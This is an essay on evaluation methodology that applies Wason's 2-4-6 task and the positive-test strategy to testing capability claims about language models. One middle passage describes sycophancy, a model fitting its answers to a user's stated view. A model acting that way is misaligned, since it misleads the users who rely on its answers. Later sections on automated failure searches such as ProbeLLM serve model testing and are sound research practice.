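# Wason's positive-test strategy as a model for testing claims about language models

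## Wason's number task and what a capability claim is

The 2-4-6 task is a laboratory puzzle about how people test their own guesses. Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, published it in 1960, and psychologists still use it. A subject tries to work out a rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and hearing whether each one fits. Most of Wason's subjects mainly proposed sequences that fitted the rule they already had in mind, and most confidently announced a wrong rule.

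People who evaluate language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do something that seems similar. They start with a claim about what a model can do, test the model on a set of cases and count the successes. If people tend to choose cases they expect to succeed, perhaps evaluators should deliberately look for cases where the claim fails. Hardly anyone has explicitly argued for this from Wason's results, and whether the inference holds depends on how closely evaluating a model resembles Wason's task.

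### The task and its results

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes individual sessions with 29 psychology undergraduates. Wason told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind, which concerned the relation between the three numbers and not their absolute size. The student then wrote down three numbers and a reason for choosing them, and Wason said whether they conformed. Students could try as many triples as they wanted, with a written record in view so that they didn't have to rely on memory. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so, and they continued until they got it right, gave up or passed 45 minutes.

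The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The task is difficult because the example, 2, 4, 6, suggests a narrower rule, such as "increasing by two". Every triple that increases by two is also in increasing order, so a student who tries only such triples will always hear yes, and there are infinitely many to try. In earlier experiments of this kind, the psychologist Jerome Bruner and his colleagues laid out 81 cards in front of the subject, who could be reminded that other rules were possible by seeing a card outside the current guess. Wason's students had no such display, so they had to think of triples outside their guess themselves.

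One 19-year-old in her first year tried 1 3 5, then 16 18 20, then 99 101 103, to test the rule that each number is two more than the last, and heard yes each time. She announced the rule, remarking that the numbers could hardly have any other connection, and Wason told her it was wrong. After one more triple, 1 5 9, she announced that the middle number was the average of the outer two, which was also wrong. After three more triples, she arrived at the rule that the third number equals the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the averaging rule in different words. Wason saw several students reword a rule and believe they had changed it. She tried four more triples, two of them descending, and gave up at 45 minutes.

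A 25-year-old in her third year found the rule in nine minutes without announcing a wrong one. She began in much the same way, with 12 24 36 and 8 10 12, but then varied one feature after another. With 2 6 10 she changed the size of the step. With 6 4 2 she reversed the order, and got the only no of her session. She then tried 2 6 8 and 8 54 98, which have no regular step, and 1 17 23, which are not even numbers. After two more ascending triples she announced "ascending numbers". Her progress came mostly from the yes answers. The yes to 2 6 8 ruled out every rule that requires a regular step, and the yes to 1 17 23 ruled out every rule that requires even numbers. The no to 6 4 2 could not eliminate "increasing by two", because that rule also excludes 6 4 2.

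Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule at the first attempt. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced anything. Of the 13 who announced one wrong rule, ten got it right on their next try. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the number who eventually found the rule at 21 of 29. So most students recovered, but only after an authority had told them they were wrong. Wason knew this was artificial: "In real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences".

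Wason compared how the students tested by dividing the number of triples incompatible with a student's written reasons by the number compatible with them. The mean ratio was 1.79 for the six students whose first answer was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first answer was wrong. The gap is large, but six is a small group, and those students also tested for longer, averaging eight triples before announcing a rule, against fewer than four for the others. Wason did not assign anyone to a way of testing, so these figures are a correlation.

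The ratio is also easy to misread, because it measures how readily people abandoned an old idea. Wason checked each written reason against the triple it came with and against all later triples, so a triple could count as incompatible because it clashed with an idea the student had already dropped. Every reason the 25-year-old wrote down fitted its own triple, yet nearly all her later triples clashed with her early reasons. Jhaveri and colleagues restate the ratio as a count of tests that contradict the subject's *current* hypothesis, which is a simpler measure than Wason's.

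Later studies have reproduced the basic result. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro's *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (2025) cites several studies in which only about 20% of participants succeeded at the first attempt, close to Wason's six in 29. In their own experiment, 22 of the 60 people who received no training found the rule within three attempts.

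Wason wanted to see what people did after evidence had supported their hypothesis, and he insisted that the success rate was never the point. *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*, by his former students Evans and Johnson-Laird (2003), recounts a later study in which he asked people who had announced a wrong rule how they could find out if they were wrong. Most said they would keep producing examples that fitted their rule.

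### Positive tests, negative tests and falsification

The clearest vocabulary for all this comes from Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They write H for the set of cases that fit the tester's hypothesis and T for the set of cases that really have the property in question. A *positive test* examines a case inside H, where the tester expects the property. A *negative test* examines a case outside H, where the tester expects it to be missing. *Falsification* is a result that contradicts the hypothesis, and either kind of test can produce one. For a student whose hypothesis is "increasing by two", the possibilities are these:

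| Test | Example | The answer is yes | The answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 6 8 10 | Agrees with the hypothesis, which may still be wrong | Falsifies the hypothesis |
| Negative | 2 4 7 | Falsifies the hypothesis | Agrees with the hypothesis, which may still be wrong |

In Wason's task, a positive test of "increasing by two" can never get a no, because every triple that fits this hypothesis (the set H) also fits the experimenter's rule (the set T). This depends on the rule Wason chose. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the positive test 1 3 5 would have got a no and falsified the hypothesis. Negative tests could not have falsified it, since any triple that breaks "increasing by two" also breaks "consecutive even numbers". Which kind of test is more likely to falsify a hypothesis depends on the sizes of H and T, and Klayman and Ha work out the probabilities.

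They call the habit Wason observed the *positive-test strategy*, in which people mostly examine cases where they expect the property to be present. The term describes which cases people pick, not their motives. "Seeking disconfirmation", they point out, can mean examining cases where one predicts that the property is absent, or examining the cases most likely to prove one wrong. In the 2-4-6 task these are the same cases, so the two meanings are easy to confuse.

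The usual label, "confirmation bias", does not distinguish between them, and it covers much else. Klayman and Ha found researchers using it for discrediting unwelcome evidence and for running tests that carry little risk of a contrary result, and Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, explicitly uses it as a generic term for bolstering a belief whose truth is in question. Someone who tries 8 10 12 has not yet done any of those things. Nickerson also reports an objection that N. E. Wetherick raised in 1962, two years after Wason's paper, that one cannot tell from a triple alone what the person was trying to do. A student who proposes 3 5 7 may be looking for support for "increasing by two", or may be trying to rule out "ascending even numbers", in which case a yes is the disconfirming evidence they wanted.

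Some work on AI still uses the older label. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) have language models play a version of the game with categories of words instead of numbers. They call the share of positive tests in a game its "confirmation bias", even though they adopt Klayman and Ha's analysis and built their games so that positive tests would be mostly uninformative. Jhaveri and colleagues also have models play the game, with numbers. In both studies the language model takes the student's role, whereas in this report's comparison a human evaluator takes that role and investigates the model.

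### Language models, benchmarks and capability claims

A language model is a program that produces text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nobody can tell from that training alone what the model will be good at. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers want to attribute capabilities such as legal reasoning to systems that learned to predict tokens, and they have to infer those capabilities from test scores.

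The standard tool is a benchmark, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as "a curated selection of questions and answers". An evaluator puts every question to the model, marks the answers and reports the share that are correct. Because every model gets the same questions, benchmarks are good for comparing systems, and *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) notes that people build them for this purpose.

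A *capability claim* states that a model succeeds on a described class of tasks, usually at a stated rate, for example that it finds the termination date in English-language contracts 95% of the time. The score comes from the sample of contracts the evaluator tried, but the claim covers all the others as well. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the share of a benchmark's own questions that a model gets right, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark could have contained different questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*,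 AI researchers mostly report the benchmark result as if it were the capability.

Even if the questions properly sample the wider universe, they may not measure the ability that the claim names. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks from leading conferences, warns that where the link between task and ability is weak, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. For example, a model might find termination dates by picking the last date in each document. It would do well on any collection of contracts in which the termination date comes last.

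A model that has only learned to predict text tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so developers train it further on human approval. In the common version, people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Where raters can tell a right answer from a wrong one, this pushes the model towards right answers. But suppose a user writes that the termination date is surely 1 March. If raters choose the reply that agrees slightly more than half the time, training makes agreement more frequent, whether or not the date is right. Researchers call the resulting tendency to fit answers to the user's stated or implied view *sycophancy*. It differs from *acquiescence*, a tendency to say yes whatever the question, because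 a sycophantic model will say no to a user who plainly hopes for a no.

### From triples to prompts

With these pieces in place, the task carries over to evaluation roughly as follows.

| In the 2-4-6 task | In an evaluation |
|---|---|
| The student | The evaluator |
| The student's hypothesis, with its set H | The capability claim, with its claimed set H: the cases on which the model is supposed to succeed |
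| The experimenter's rule, with its set T | The success set T: the cases on which the model does succeed |
| A triple | A prompt |
| The yes or no | The mark for the model's answer, or a score over many answers |
| The announced rule | The published claim |

A positive test is then a prompt on which the evaluator expects the model to succeed, such as an ordinary English contract, and a negative test is one on which the evaluator expects it to fail. A *counterexample* is a valid case inside the claimed set on which the model fails, so only a positive test can reveal one. Wason told students when the rule they announced was wrong, but nothing in the table corresponds to this feedback. If an evaluator publishes a mistaken claim, users may report the mistake, but it is also possible that nobody will.

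Applying Wason's task to language models brings in the task's assumptions. Klayman and Ha observe that tasks of this type assume error-free feedback and count every rule except the correct one as wrong, however close it is. In an evaluation, error-free feedback means that answers are marked correctly and that the model's answer under test is a fair sample of what it does elsewhere.

The mapping also assumes a fixed rule. Wason chose his rule before the student arrived, and nothing the student wrote could change it. The success set would likewise have to stay the same regardless of who is asking, how they word the question and how many times they have asked before. In NIST's figures, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on a test of whether arguments are logically valid, but their answers to a given question varied less between attempts on the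 table problems than on the logic test. If a model gets the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another, an evaluator needs a convention for deciding whether that question belongs to T.

Wason's task also assumes that the rule holds without exception, so a single yes to 2 4 7 refutes "increasing by two". A claim of 95% success allows for five failures in every hundred contracts, so one failure does not refute it.

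The student's hypothesis must also match the experimenter's rule exactly, so it is wrong if it includes a triple that breaks the rule or excludes one that obeys it. Capability claims seldom have this form. "The model finds termination dates in English contracts" implies nothing about French contracts, so a success on a French contract doesn't contradict it. A negative test can contradict a capability claim only if the claim also sets a limit, such as "in English contracts but not in French ones".

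Finally, Wason chose his example to suggest hypotheses narrower than the true rule. A capability claim may also be too narrow, as "increasing by two" was, and understate what the model can do, but it may instead be too broad and include cases where the model fails.

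## The view that evaluations should hunt for counterexamples

The main argument for hunting counterexamples is older than Wason's task and comes from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper built his account of scientific method on an asymmetry between verifying a general statement and falsifying it. No number of white swans verifies "all swans are white", because the next swan could be black, but a single black swan falsifies it. Popper (1934), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, rejected inductive logic and proposed "the deductive method of testing", in which scientists test a hypothesis against experience only after putting it forward.

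On this view, an evaluator who keeps giving a model ordinary contracts learns little from each new success and should look for a contract on which the model fails. One failure can refute a universal claim that no number of successes can prove, but this asymmetry doesn't determine how much credit a claim deserves when the search finds no failures. It also applies poorly to a claim of 95% success, which a single failure doesn't contradict.

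### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has spent much of her career on both problems. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have passed a test that it would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. This probability is the *severity* of the test. Mayo takes the word from Popper, who in her view never worked the idea out adequately or developed it for statistics, where even a refutation is nearly always probabilistic.

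The severity of a test depends on the test itself, not on the tester's attitude. Mayo notes that some readers take Popper to ask only for a sincere attempt to find flaws, and she denies that this is enough. In Wason's task, for example, a student might sincerely suspect that "increasing by two" breaks down for large numbers and try 1000 1002 1004, but that test could not have gone against the hypothesis.

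In her earlier book, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), Mayo describes trials at Duke University that promised to choose each patient's chemotherapy using a model that predicted how tumours would respond. More than 100 people signed up between 2007 and 2010. The developers were supposed to check the model on samples they had not used to build it. A whistleblower had warned that they kept only the samples that fitted the model best and removed more than half of the originals. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the samples used to build the model separate from those used to test it, the model predicted no better than chance. The developers' check had supported the model, but it would have supported almost any model, which Mayo calls "bad evidence, no test".

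### Twenty contracts

The same reasoning works on a capability claim. Suppose a developer claims that a model uses a general method to find the termination date in 95% of English-language contracts. A rival explanation is that the model has memorized contracts from its training text. If so, it gets 95% of those contracts right, but only 60% of contracts altered so that the memorized answer no longer helps. The evaluator tries 20 contracts and passes the model if it gets at least 18 right.

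If each contract is an independent trial with the same chance of success, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 18, 19 and 20 right. For exactly 18, there are 190 ways to choose the two contracts that go wrong.

| Number right | Rival on familiar contracts (95% each) | Rival on altered contracts (60% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 190 × 0.95¹⁸ × 0.05² = 0.189 | 190 × 0.6¹⁸ × 0.4² = 0.0031 |
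| 19 | 20 × 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05 = 0.377 | 20 × 0.6¹⁹ × 0.4 = 0.0005 |
| 20 | 0.95²⁰ = 0.358 | 0.6²⁰ = 0.00004 |
| 18 or more | about 0.92 | about 0.004 |

A model with the general method passes about 92% of the time on either set of contracts. On familiar contracts, a model that fits the rival explanation passes just as often, so a pass gives no reason to prefer either explanation. On altered contracts, the rival model passes about 0.4% of the time, so a model with the general method is roughly 250 times as likely to pass. Both tests use the same number of contracts and the same pass mark, so the altered set is a more severe test only because of which contracts it contains.

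The claim still predicts success on the altered contracts, so they are positive tests in Klayman and Ha's sense. Looking for counterexamples here means choosing positive tests on which a rival claim predicts failure.

Mayo would not consider the 250 sufficient. She warns against treating data as good evidence for a hypothesis just because they fit it much better than one competitor, when other hypotheses are possible. Her example is a single white swan. It refutes "all swans are black", and so favours "90% of swans are white" over that competitor by an infinite ratio, but it hardly tests the 90% figure. The contract test has the same weakness. A model that succeeds on 85% of altered contracts also falls short of the claim, but it would get 18 or more of the 20 right about 40% of the time, so the test is poor at ruling out this model, though it is severe against the rival that scores 60%.

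Ruling out every rate below 95% takes more than 20 contracts, because a model with a rate just under 95% gets all 20 right about 36% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, the evaluator needs 59 contracts with no failures, which a model that succeeds on 95% would manage only about 5% of the time. A developer who wants a severely tested claim therefore has to claim a somewhat lower success rate than the model can achieve.

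The evaluator must also settle the test in advance. Suppose the rival gets 100 different sets of 20 altered contracts, and the developer publishes only the best result. The rival then has about a 30% chance of passing on at least one set, compared with 0.4% on a single set. Mayo calls such practices biasing selection effects. This one is easy to carry out because running a model a hundred times costs little money.

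### Ruling out weaker explanations

The rival was given in the example, but a real evaluator has to think of it, and several recent authors argue that this should happen before anyone credits a model with a capacity. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, applies this argument to the claim that language models can explain why people decide as they do. A model might read that someone turned down a gamble and write that the person was averse to losses. As evidence that this is explanation, researchers have offered that the model predicts choices accurately, that readers find its reasons plausible, and that its written reasoning helps it predict.

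Wang objects that much weaker systems could produce all of this. One predicts the choice from surface regularities and then attaches a story to its prediction. Another learns the choice first and then writes reasons to fit it. A third repeats textbook psychology. If these systems would pass the same evaluation, the evaluation has not shown that the model explains anything. Wang's rule is to credit a model with the strongest claim the evidence supports and no more.

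The remedy is to find cases where the weaker systems would behave differently from a system with the claimed capacity. Wang suggests withholding the person's choice from the model, swapping it for another or changing it counterfactually, then checking whether the explanation stays aligned with what it is supposed to explain. If a model is told that the person accepted the gamble when they actually refused it, and its account is just as convincing, it is probably writing explanations to fit whatever choice it is given.

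An evaluator could invent endless rivals, so the demand needs a limit. Wang asks a study only to identify the rivals that its own design makes plausible and to show how the evidence separates them from the claim. This is weaker than what Mayo requires, but it may be the most a study can do. An evaluator can rule out every success rate below 95% by testing enough contracts, because those rates are a definite set of possibilities, but there is no definite set of ways to get the right answer without understanding contracts.

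*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) turns the same concern into a procedure for designing benchmarks. The designer specifies the claimed capability, identifies the theoretical assumptions behind it, and works out what a system and its environment would need for those assumptions to hold. The designer then checks whether the proposed test can distinguish the capability from simpler behaviour that imitates it. A benchmark fails this check if a system can pass it without the required mechanism. One way to fail is "context blindness", where the test never varies the setting and so cannot distinguish general competence from skill at one family of tasks.

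How much of this an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Kalaitzidis is concerned with ambitious claims, such as that a system learns autonomously, which are partly about the mechanism. The claim that a model finds 95% of termination dates is only about accuracy. It would be true even if the model worked by rote, as long as it got 95% of all English contracts right, including altered ones. For claims of this kind, a rival explanation is useful because it helps the evaluator decide where to look for failures among the cases the claim covers.

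### Altered pairs

The simplest way to look for a counterexample is to slightly change a case the model already gets right. The previous section mentioned a model that finds termination dates by picking the last date in the document. An evaluator who suspects this can take a contract that the model reads correctly, add a later, unrelated date, such as the date of a site visit, and ask again. The right answer has not changed, so a model that now gives the date of the visit has produced a counterexample. The evaluator can also edit only the termination clause, so that the right answer changes. A model that still gives the old answer was probably relying on memory.

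The design is informative because it compares two versions of the same contract. A model could fail on a single unfamiliar contract for many reasons, such as length, poor scanning or odd vocabulary. If it succeeds on one version and fails on another that differs by one sentence, the evaluator can rule out most of those causes. The evaluator has to check that the altered contract is still valid and has a definite answer. It also helps to repeat each version several times, because a model that answers inconsistently can succeed on one and fail on the other by luck.

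### A test built from a named rival

A more formal design starts from the rival explanation and derives a statistic for which the rival and the claim predict different values. The clearest recent example, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), concerns predictive algorithms rather than language models. It considers programs that output the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an applicant would do well at law school. Developers can't observe "doing well" directly, so they train the algorithm on a stand-in such as grades, and it may end up predicting something else, such as the applicant's race.

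Coston calls the acceptable stand-ins "permissible proxies" and the outcomes that the algorithm should not predict "impermissible proxies". An algorithm has *discriminant validity* if it predicts the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one. The procedure's null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until the data reject it, is that the algorithm predicts an impermissible proxy such as race at least as well as it predicts one of the permissible proxies.

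To test this, Coston first uses a set of people reserved for calibration to convert the algorithm's score into a separate probability for each outcome, such as getting high grades, passing the bar exam or being white. For each person in a separate evaluation set, the procedure then calculates a loss for each outcome, which measures how far the probability was from the truth, and ranks the losses from smallest to largest. If the algorithm predicts race relatively badly, race will tend to have the largest loss. The procedure averages the rank of race over everyone and compares it with the averages that result from shuffling the outcome labels within each person. The algorithm passes only if race's average rank is higher than shuffling would plausibly produce. The procedure limits the chance of a false pass to 5% across all the tests in the family.

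The data came from the US Law School Admission Council. Coston trained three models to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median, using the student's admission test score and undergraduate grades. One was an ordinary logistic regression. The other two used a technique meant to remove information about race in one model and gender in the other. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam.

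The ordinary model passed the test for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best predicted for only 2.4%. The model adjusted for gender also passed. The ordinary model failed the test for race, which was the best predicted outcome for 91% of people. The model adjusted for race failed too, although the adjustment would have appeared to work in a simple table of correlations.

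The 91% is less damning than it looks, because 93% of people in these data count as white. A calibrated score with no information about race would give everyone a 93% chance of being white. Its average logarithmic loss, the measure used for the ranking, would be about 0.25, against 0.69 for an uninformative guess about whether someone's grades are above the median. Race would therefore look well predicted whatever the model had learned. The chance that the model scores a randomly chosen person with the outcome above one without it is better evidence, because it does not depend on how common the outcome is. For the ordinary model, this chance was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome it was trained on.

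Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive, since the sample may have been too small. Coston applies this rule strictly in a second analysis, which tested whether COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25 or being Black. The test for age was far from passing. The test for race narrowly failed, with a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the null hypothesis were true) of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston reports both as "not yet falsified" and draws no firmer conclusion.

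So the procedure can reject the rival hypothesis, that the algorithm has the flaw, even though the title refers to falsifying validity. It presumes that the flaw is there, and a pass counts as evidence against it because a flawed algorithm would rarely pass. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach to scientific hypotheses. In its system, POPPER, one language model designs an experiment and another carries it out. The experiments try to refute the null hypothesis, for instance that a gene has no effect on a disease. In a comparison with nine biostatisticians and computational biologists, POPPER did about as well in a tenth of the time. An evaluator could treat a capability claim the same way, by presuming that the model falls short of the stated rate until the evidence makes that hard to believe.

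### Searching for failures

Altered pairs and named rivals both depend on somebody suspecting a particular weakness. When nobody does, the evaluator can search adaptively, using the result of each test to choose the next. People do this when they probe a chatbot by hand and follow up on answers that look doubtful. Since at least 2022, researchers have also used other language models to do this.

ProbeLLM is a well-documented example. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, begin with questions from an existing benchmark and repeat the following loop until the budget runs out:

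1. The program chooses between a broad search, for topics it has not covered, and a local search around a question it has already tried.
2. Within that search it picks an earlier question to build on. Each candidate's score is the share of its follow-up questions that the target model got wrong, plus a bonus that shrinks as the program returns to it. The bonus prevents the program from digging forever in the first weak spot it finds.
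3. A second language model writes a new question. In the local search it changes a name or an attribute and keeps the topic. It can search the web and run code to establish the right answer.
4. The target model answers, and a judge model compares the answer with the established one.
5. The program records the result for the new question and for every question on the path that led to it, which changes the scores for the next round.

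The program then groups similar failures and tries to describe what each group has in common, using a version of the altered pair. It matches failures at the edge of a group with the most similar questions that the target answered correctly, then prompts a language model to describe the weakness by comparing them.

ProbeLLM tested 12 models, starting from five benchmarks, and the models got between 31% and 90% of its generated questions wrong. When the search started from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, failed 68% of the questions and DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, failed 86% of the questions ProbeLLM generated from MMLU, compared with 67% and 46% for two earlier search methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures on the existing benchmarks fell into two groups, while those that ProbeLLM found fell into 11. The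 average cost per question stayed below ten cents.

These percentages measure how efficiently ProbeLLM finds failures, not how often a model fails in ordinary use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* explains that a benchmark score supports an inference to new cases only if the questions are something like an independent random sample of them, and ProbeLLM is designed to seek out questions that models get wrong. The percentages show that counterexamples are easy to find, at least for models of that generation, and the groupings show where they cluster.

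A search that gets credit for failures will also find bad questions, since a question with a wrong reference answer looks like a failure by the target. ProbeLLM uses only questions whose answers it can verify, and the team had people audit a selection of questions, answers and verdicts. But in the main experiment GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers, so it could make the same mistake in both roles. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into the search. It trains one model to ask questions about images that a target model will get wrong, and a separate verifier judges both question and answer. A question counts as valid only if it meets all four of the verifier's criteria. Otherwise the questioner could earn its reward with unanswerable questions.

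Someone hunting for counterexamples can also end up reasoning more like Wason's students. After finding five failures on contracts with amended dates, they will be tempted to announce that the model cannot handle amendments, which is a new hypothesis based only on the few cases that suggested it. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how often such claims are wrong. They had language models look for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, then tried to replicate each claimed pattern with 100 new queries. When the searching model relied on its own judgement about what it had found, about 40% to 95% of its discoveries were false, depending on the method.

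Their remedy requires stronger evidence when the searcher has tested more patterns. For each pattern they compute an *e-value*, which behaves like the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the pattern is not due to chance. If it is due to chance, the gambler will have no more than a dollar on average, so a large sum is evidence that the pattern is real. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10% after testing 20 patterns, a searcher who wants to announce only one needs an e-value of at least 200 for it. A searcher who wants to announce ten needs an e-value of at least 20 for each. Both thresholds would double if the searcher had tested 40 patterns.

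Adding a check of this kind to the existing search methods reduced false discoveries to around the 10% target, but testing used half the queries, and true discoveries fell by 36% on average. Madras and colleagues recover some of the loss with a method called DISCO, which sets the threshold by the number of patterns the search actually tested instead of a maximum fixed beforehand. Even a pattern that passes the check may hold only for the style of prompt the search used, a limitation they leave to future work.

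## The view that a test of expected successes can already falsify

An evaluator can prove a claim wrong without testing cases outside it. Klayman and Ha argued in 1987 that positive tests are often the better way to find an error and sometimes the only way. Wason's choice of rule hid this. On this view, a benchmark question that everyone expects the model to get right is already an attempt at falsification. How good an attempt it is depends on the way the claim is wrong.

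### How a hypothesis can relate to the truth

Klayman and Ha use the example of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to advertise its products. The hypothesized set H contains all television commercials, and the true set T contains whatever advertising would work. The two sets can relate in five ways.

| Relation | What actually works | Positive test: run a television commercial | Negative test: advertise elsewhere |
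|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded (H inside T) | Any visual advertising | Never falsifies | Can falsify, if a magazine advertisement works |
| Overlapping | Humorous advertising | Can falsify, if a serious commercial flops | Can falsify, if a funny radio spot works |
| Surrounding (T inside H) | Prime-time television only | Can falsify, if a late-night commercial flops | Never falsifies |
| Disjoint | Radio only | Always falsifies | Can falsify, if a radio spot works |
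| Coincident (H equals T) | All television commercials and nothing else | Never falsifies | Never falsifies |

Wason's students were in the embedded case. The usual lesson drawn from them is to test cases that the hypothesis predicts will fail. If a manufacturer who believes television commercials work follows that lesson, it will try posters, radio and magazines. If only prime-time television works, all of these advertisements will fail as predicted, and the manufacturer will never learn that late-night commercials fail too. In the coincident case the hypothesis is correct, but the tester could prove it only by checking every possible instance. Testers usually can't tell which case they are in, because they would already need to know what works.

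"Seeking disconfirmation" has two meanings, which lead to the same test in Wason's task but can lead to opposite tests elsewhere. McKenzie, in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, calls them disconfirmation as a goal and disconfirmation as a testing strategy, and notes that Popper recommended only the goal.

Studies in which language models play Wason's game mostly use the embedded case. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a positive test can falsify a hypothesis that is too broad, but like Wason, they generally use broad hidden rules. Models that ran relatively more negative tests found the rule more often, and Bertolazzi and colleagues found a similar correlation. Klayman and Ha's analysis predicts this correlation for games of that design, so it isn't evidence that positive testing is a poor strategy elsewhere.

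Even in these games, success didn't depend only on negative tests. Jhaveri and colleagues ran three sizes of the model Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning before each answer. With reasoning, the largest found the rule in 41% of games, up from 33%, although its ratio of negative to positive tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller models also improved while running relatively fewer negative tests.

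### Why rare properties favour positive tests

A tester who doesn't know how H and T relate can still estimate which kind of test is more likely to falsify. Klayman and Ha do this with four quantities:

- p(t) is the share of all cases that have the property.
- p(h) is the share of all cases that the hypothesis predicts will have it.
- z+ is the chance that a positive test falsifies, which is the share of H that lacks the property.
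- z− is the chance that a negative test falsifies, which is the share of cases outside H that have the property.

The tester has no direct evidence about z+ or z− before finding a falsification. But p(t) and p(h), which are often easier to estimate, constrain how z+ and z− relate. Doctors, for example, can say roughly how many people have schizophrenia without knowing what causes it.

The derivation is short. Cases outside H make up 1 − p(h) of the domain, and a share z− of them have the property, so these cases account for z−(1 − p(h)) of the whole domain. The cases inside H that have the property must account for the rest of T, which is p(t) − z−(1 − p(h)). Dividing by p(h) gives the share of H that has the property, and subtracting this from 1 gives the share that lacks it:

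z+ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z−(1 − p(h))/p(h)

If the hypothesis is about the right size, so that p(h) = p(t), the first two terms cancel:

z+ = z−(1 − p(t))/p(t)

When p(t) is below one half, the fraction (1 − p(t))/p(t) is greater than 1, and positive tests falsify more often than negative ones. The reverse is true when p(t) is above one half.

Suppose ten of 1,000 people have schizophrenia, and a hypothesis picks out ten people, six of them correctly. It wrongly includes four healthy people and misses four patients among the other 990. The two error counts are equal because the hypothesis picks out as many people as have schizophrenia. But a positive test, which checks one of the ten people picked out, has a 40% chance of finding an error, whereas a negative test, which checks one of the other 990, has a chance of about 0.4%.

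The result needs both a rare property and a hypothesis of roughly the right size. Wason's task satisfies only the first condition. Three different numbers drawn at random from a large range are in increasing order one time in six, so T covers a minority of triples. But "increasing by two" covers almost no triples, so H is far too small. With z+ at zero, the first equation then gives a z− of about one in six. A student who wrote down random triples that did not increase by two would have needed about six, on average, to get a yes that contradicted the hypothesis.

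Klayman and Ha think that people mostly form hypotheses about rare things, and McKenzie reports some support for this. In experiments, people tended to phrase "if, then" hypotheses in terms of rare events, perhaps because people look for explanations of plane crashes but not of normal flights. However, estimates of how rare something is can be wrong. One example in the 1987 paper is stars with planets, which a 1980 estimate put at a third of all stars. Astronomers now think that most stars have planets, which would reverse the paper's recommendation.

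The equations cover how to falsify a single hypothesis. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, instead consider a tester who wants to find the true rule among many candidates. If 32 rules are equally likely, the tester needs five well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The ideal question is about a case that 16 of the rules include, since either answer eliminates half of them and leaves four questions' worth of uncertainty. A question about a case that only one rule includes will probably get a no, which eliminates only that rule. On average, such a question reduces the uncertainty from five questions' worth to 4.8.

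When each rule covers a small part of the domain, a random case falls under too few of them to be a good test. A tester who can keep only a few rules in mind does better by choosing a case that those rules include, which is positive testing. This policy requires that the rules cover less than half of the domain on average, and it remains good when up to 10% of cases are exceptions to the rule. *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses* similarly proves that when each hypothesis predicts a single next event in a sequence, testing the predicted event gives the best chance of falsifying the hypothesis.

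### Overclaims and underclaims

An *overclaim* is a capability claim whose claimed set H contains all of the success set T, plus tasks the model fails. Suppose a developer claims that a model finds termination dates in contracts in any language, but it does so only in European languages. A Thai contract is a positive test, because the claim predicts success on it, and the model's failure falsifies the claim. Negative tests, which use tasks the developer ruled out, can't expose the mistake, because the model fails them as the claim predicts.

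An ordinary benchmark question is a positive test, so a benchmark can expose an overclaim even if no one designs it to be adversarial. The first equation also gives a minimum failure rate. If the claim covers 80% of a domain and the model succeeds on 60% of the domain, then z+ is at least 1 − 60/80, meaning the model must fail on at least a quarter of the claimed cases. This minimum applies to questions drawn at random from everything the claim covers. If the developer's benchmark contains only English and French contracts, it can't expose the problem with Thai, even though every question is a positive test.

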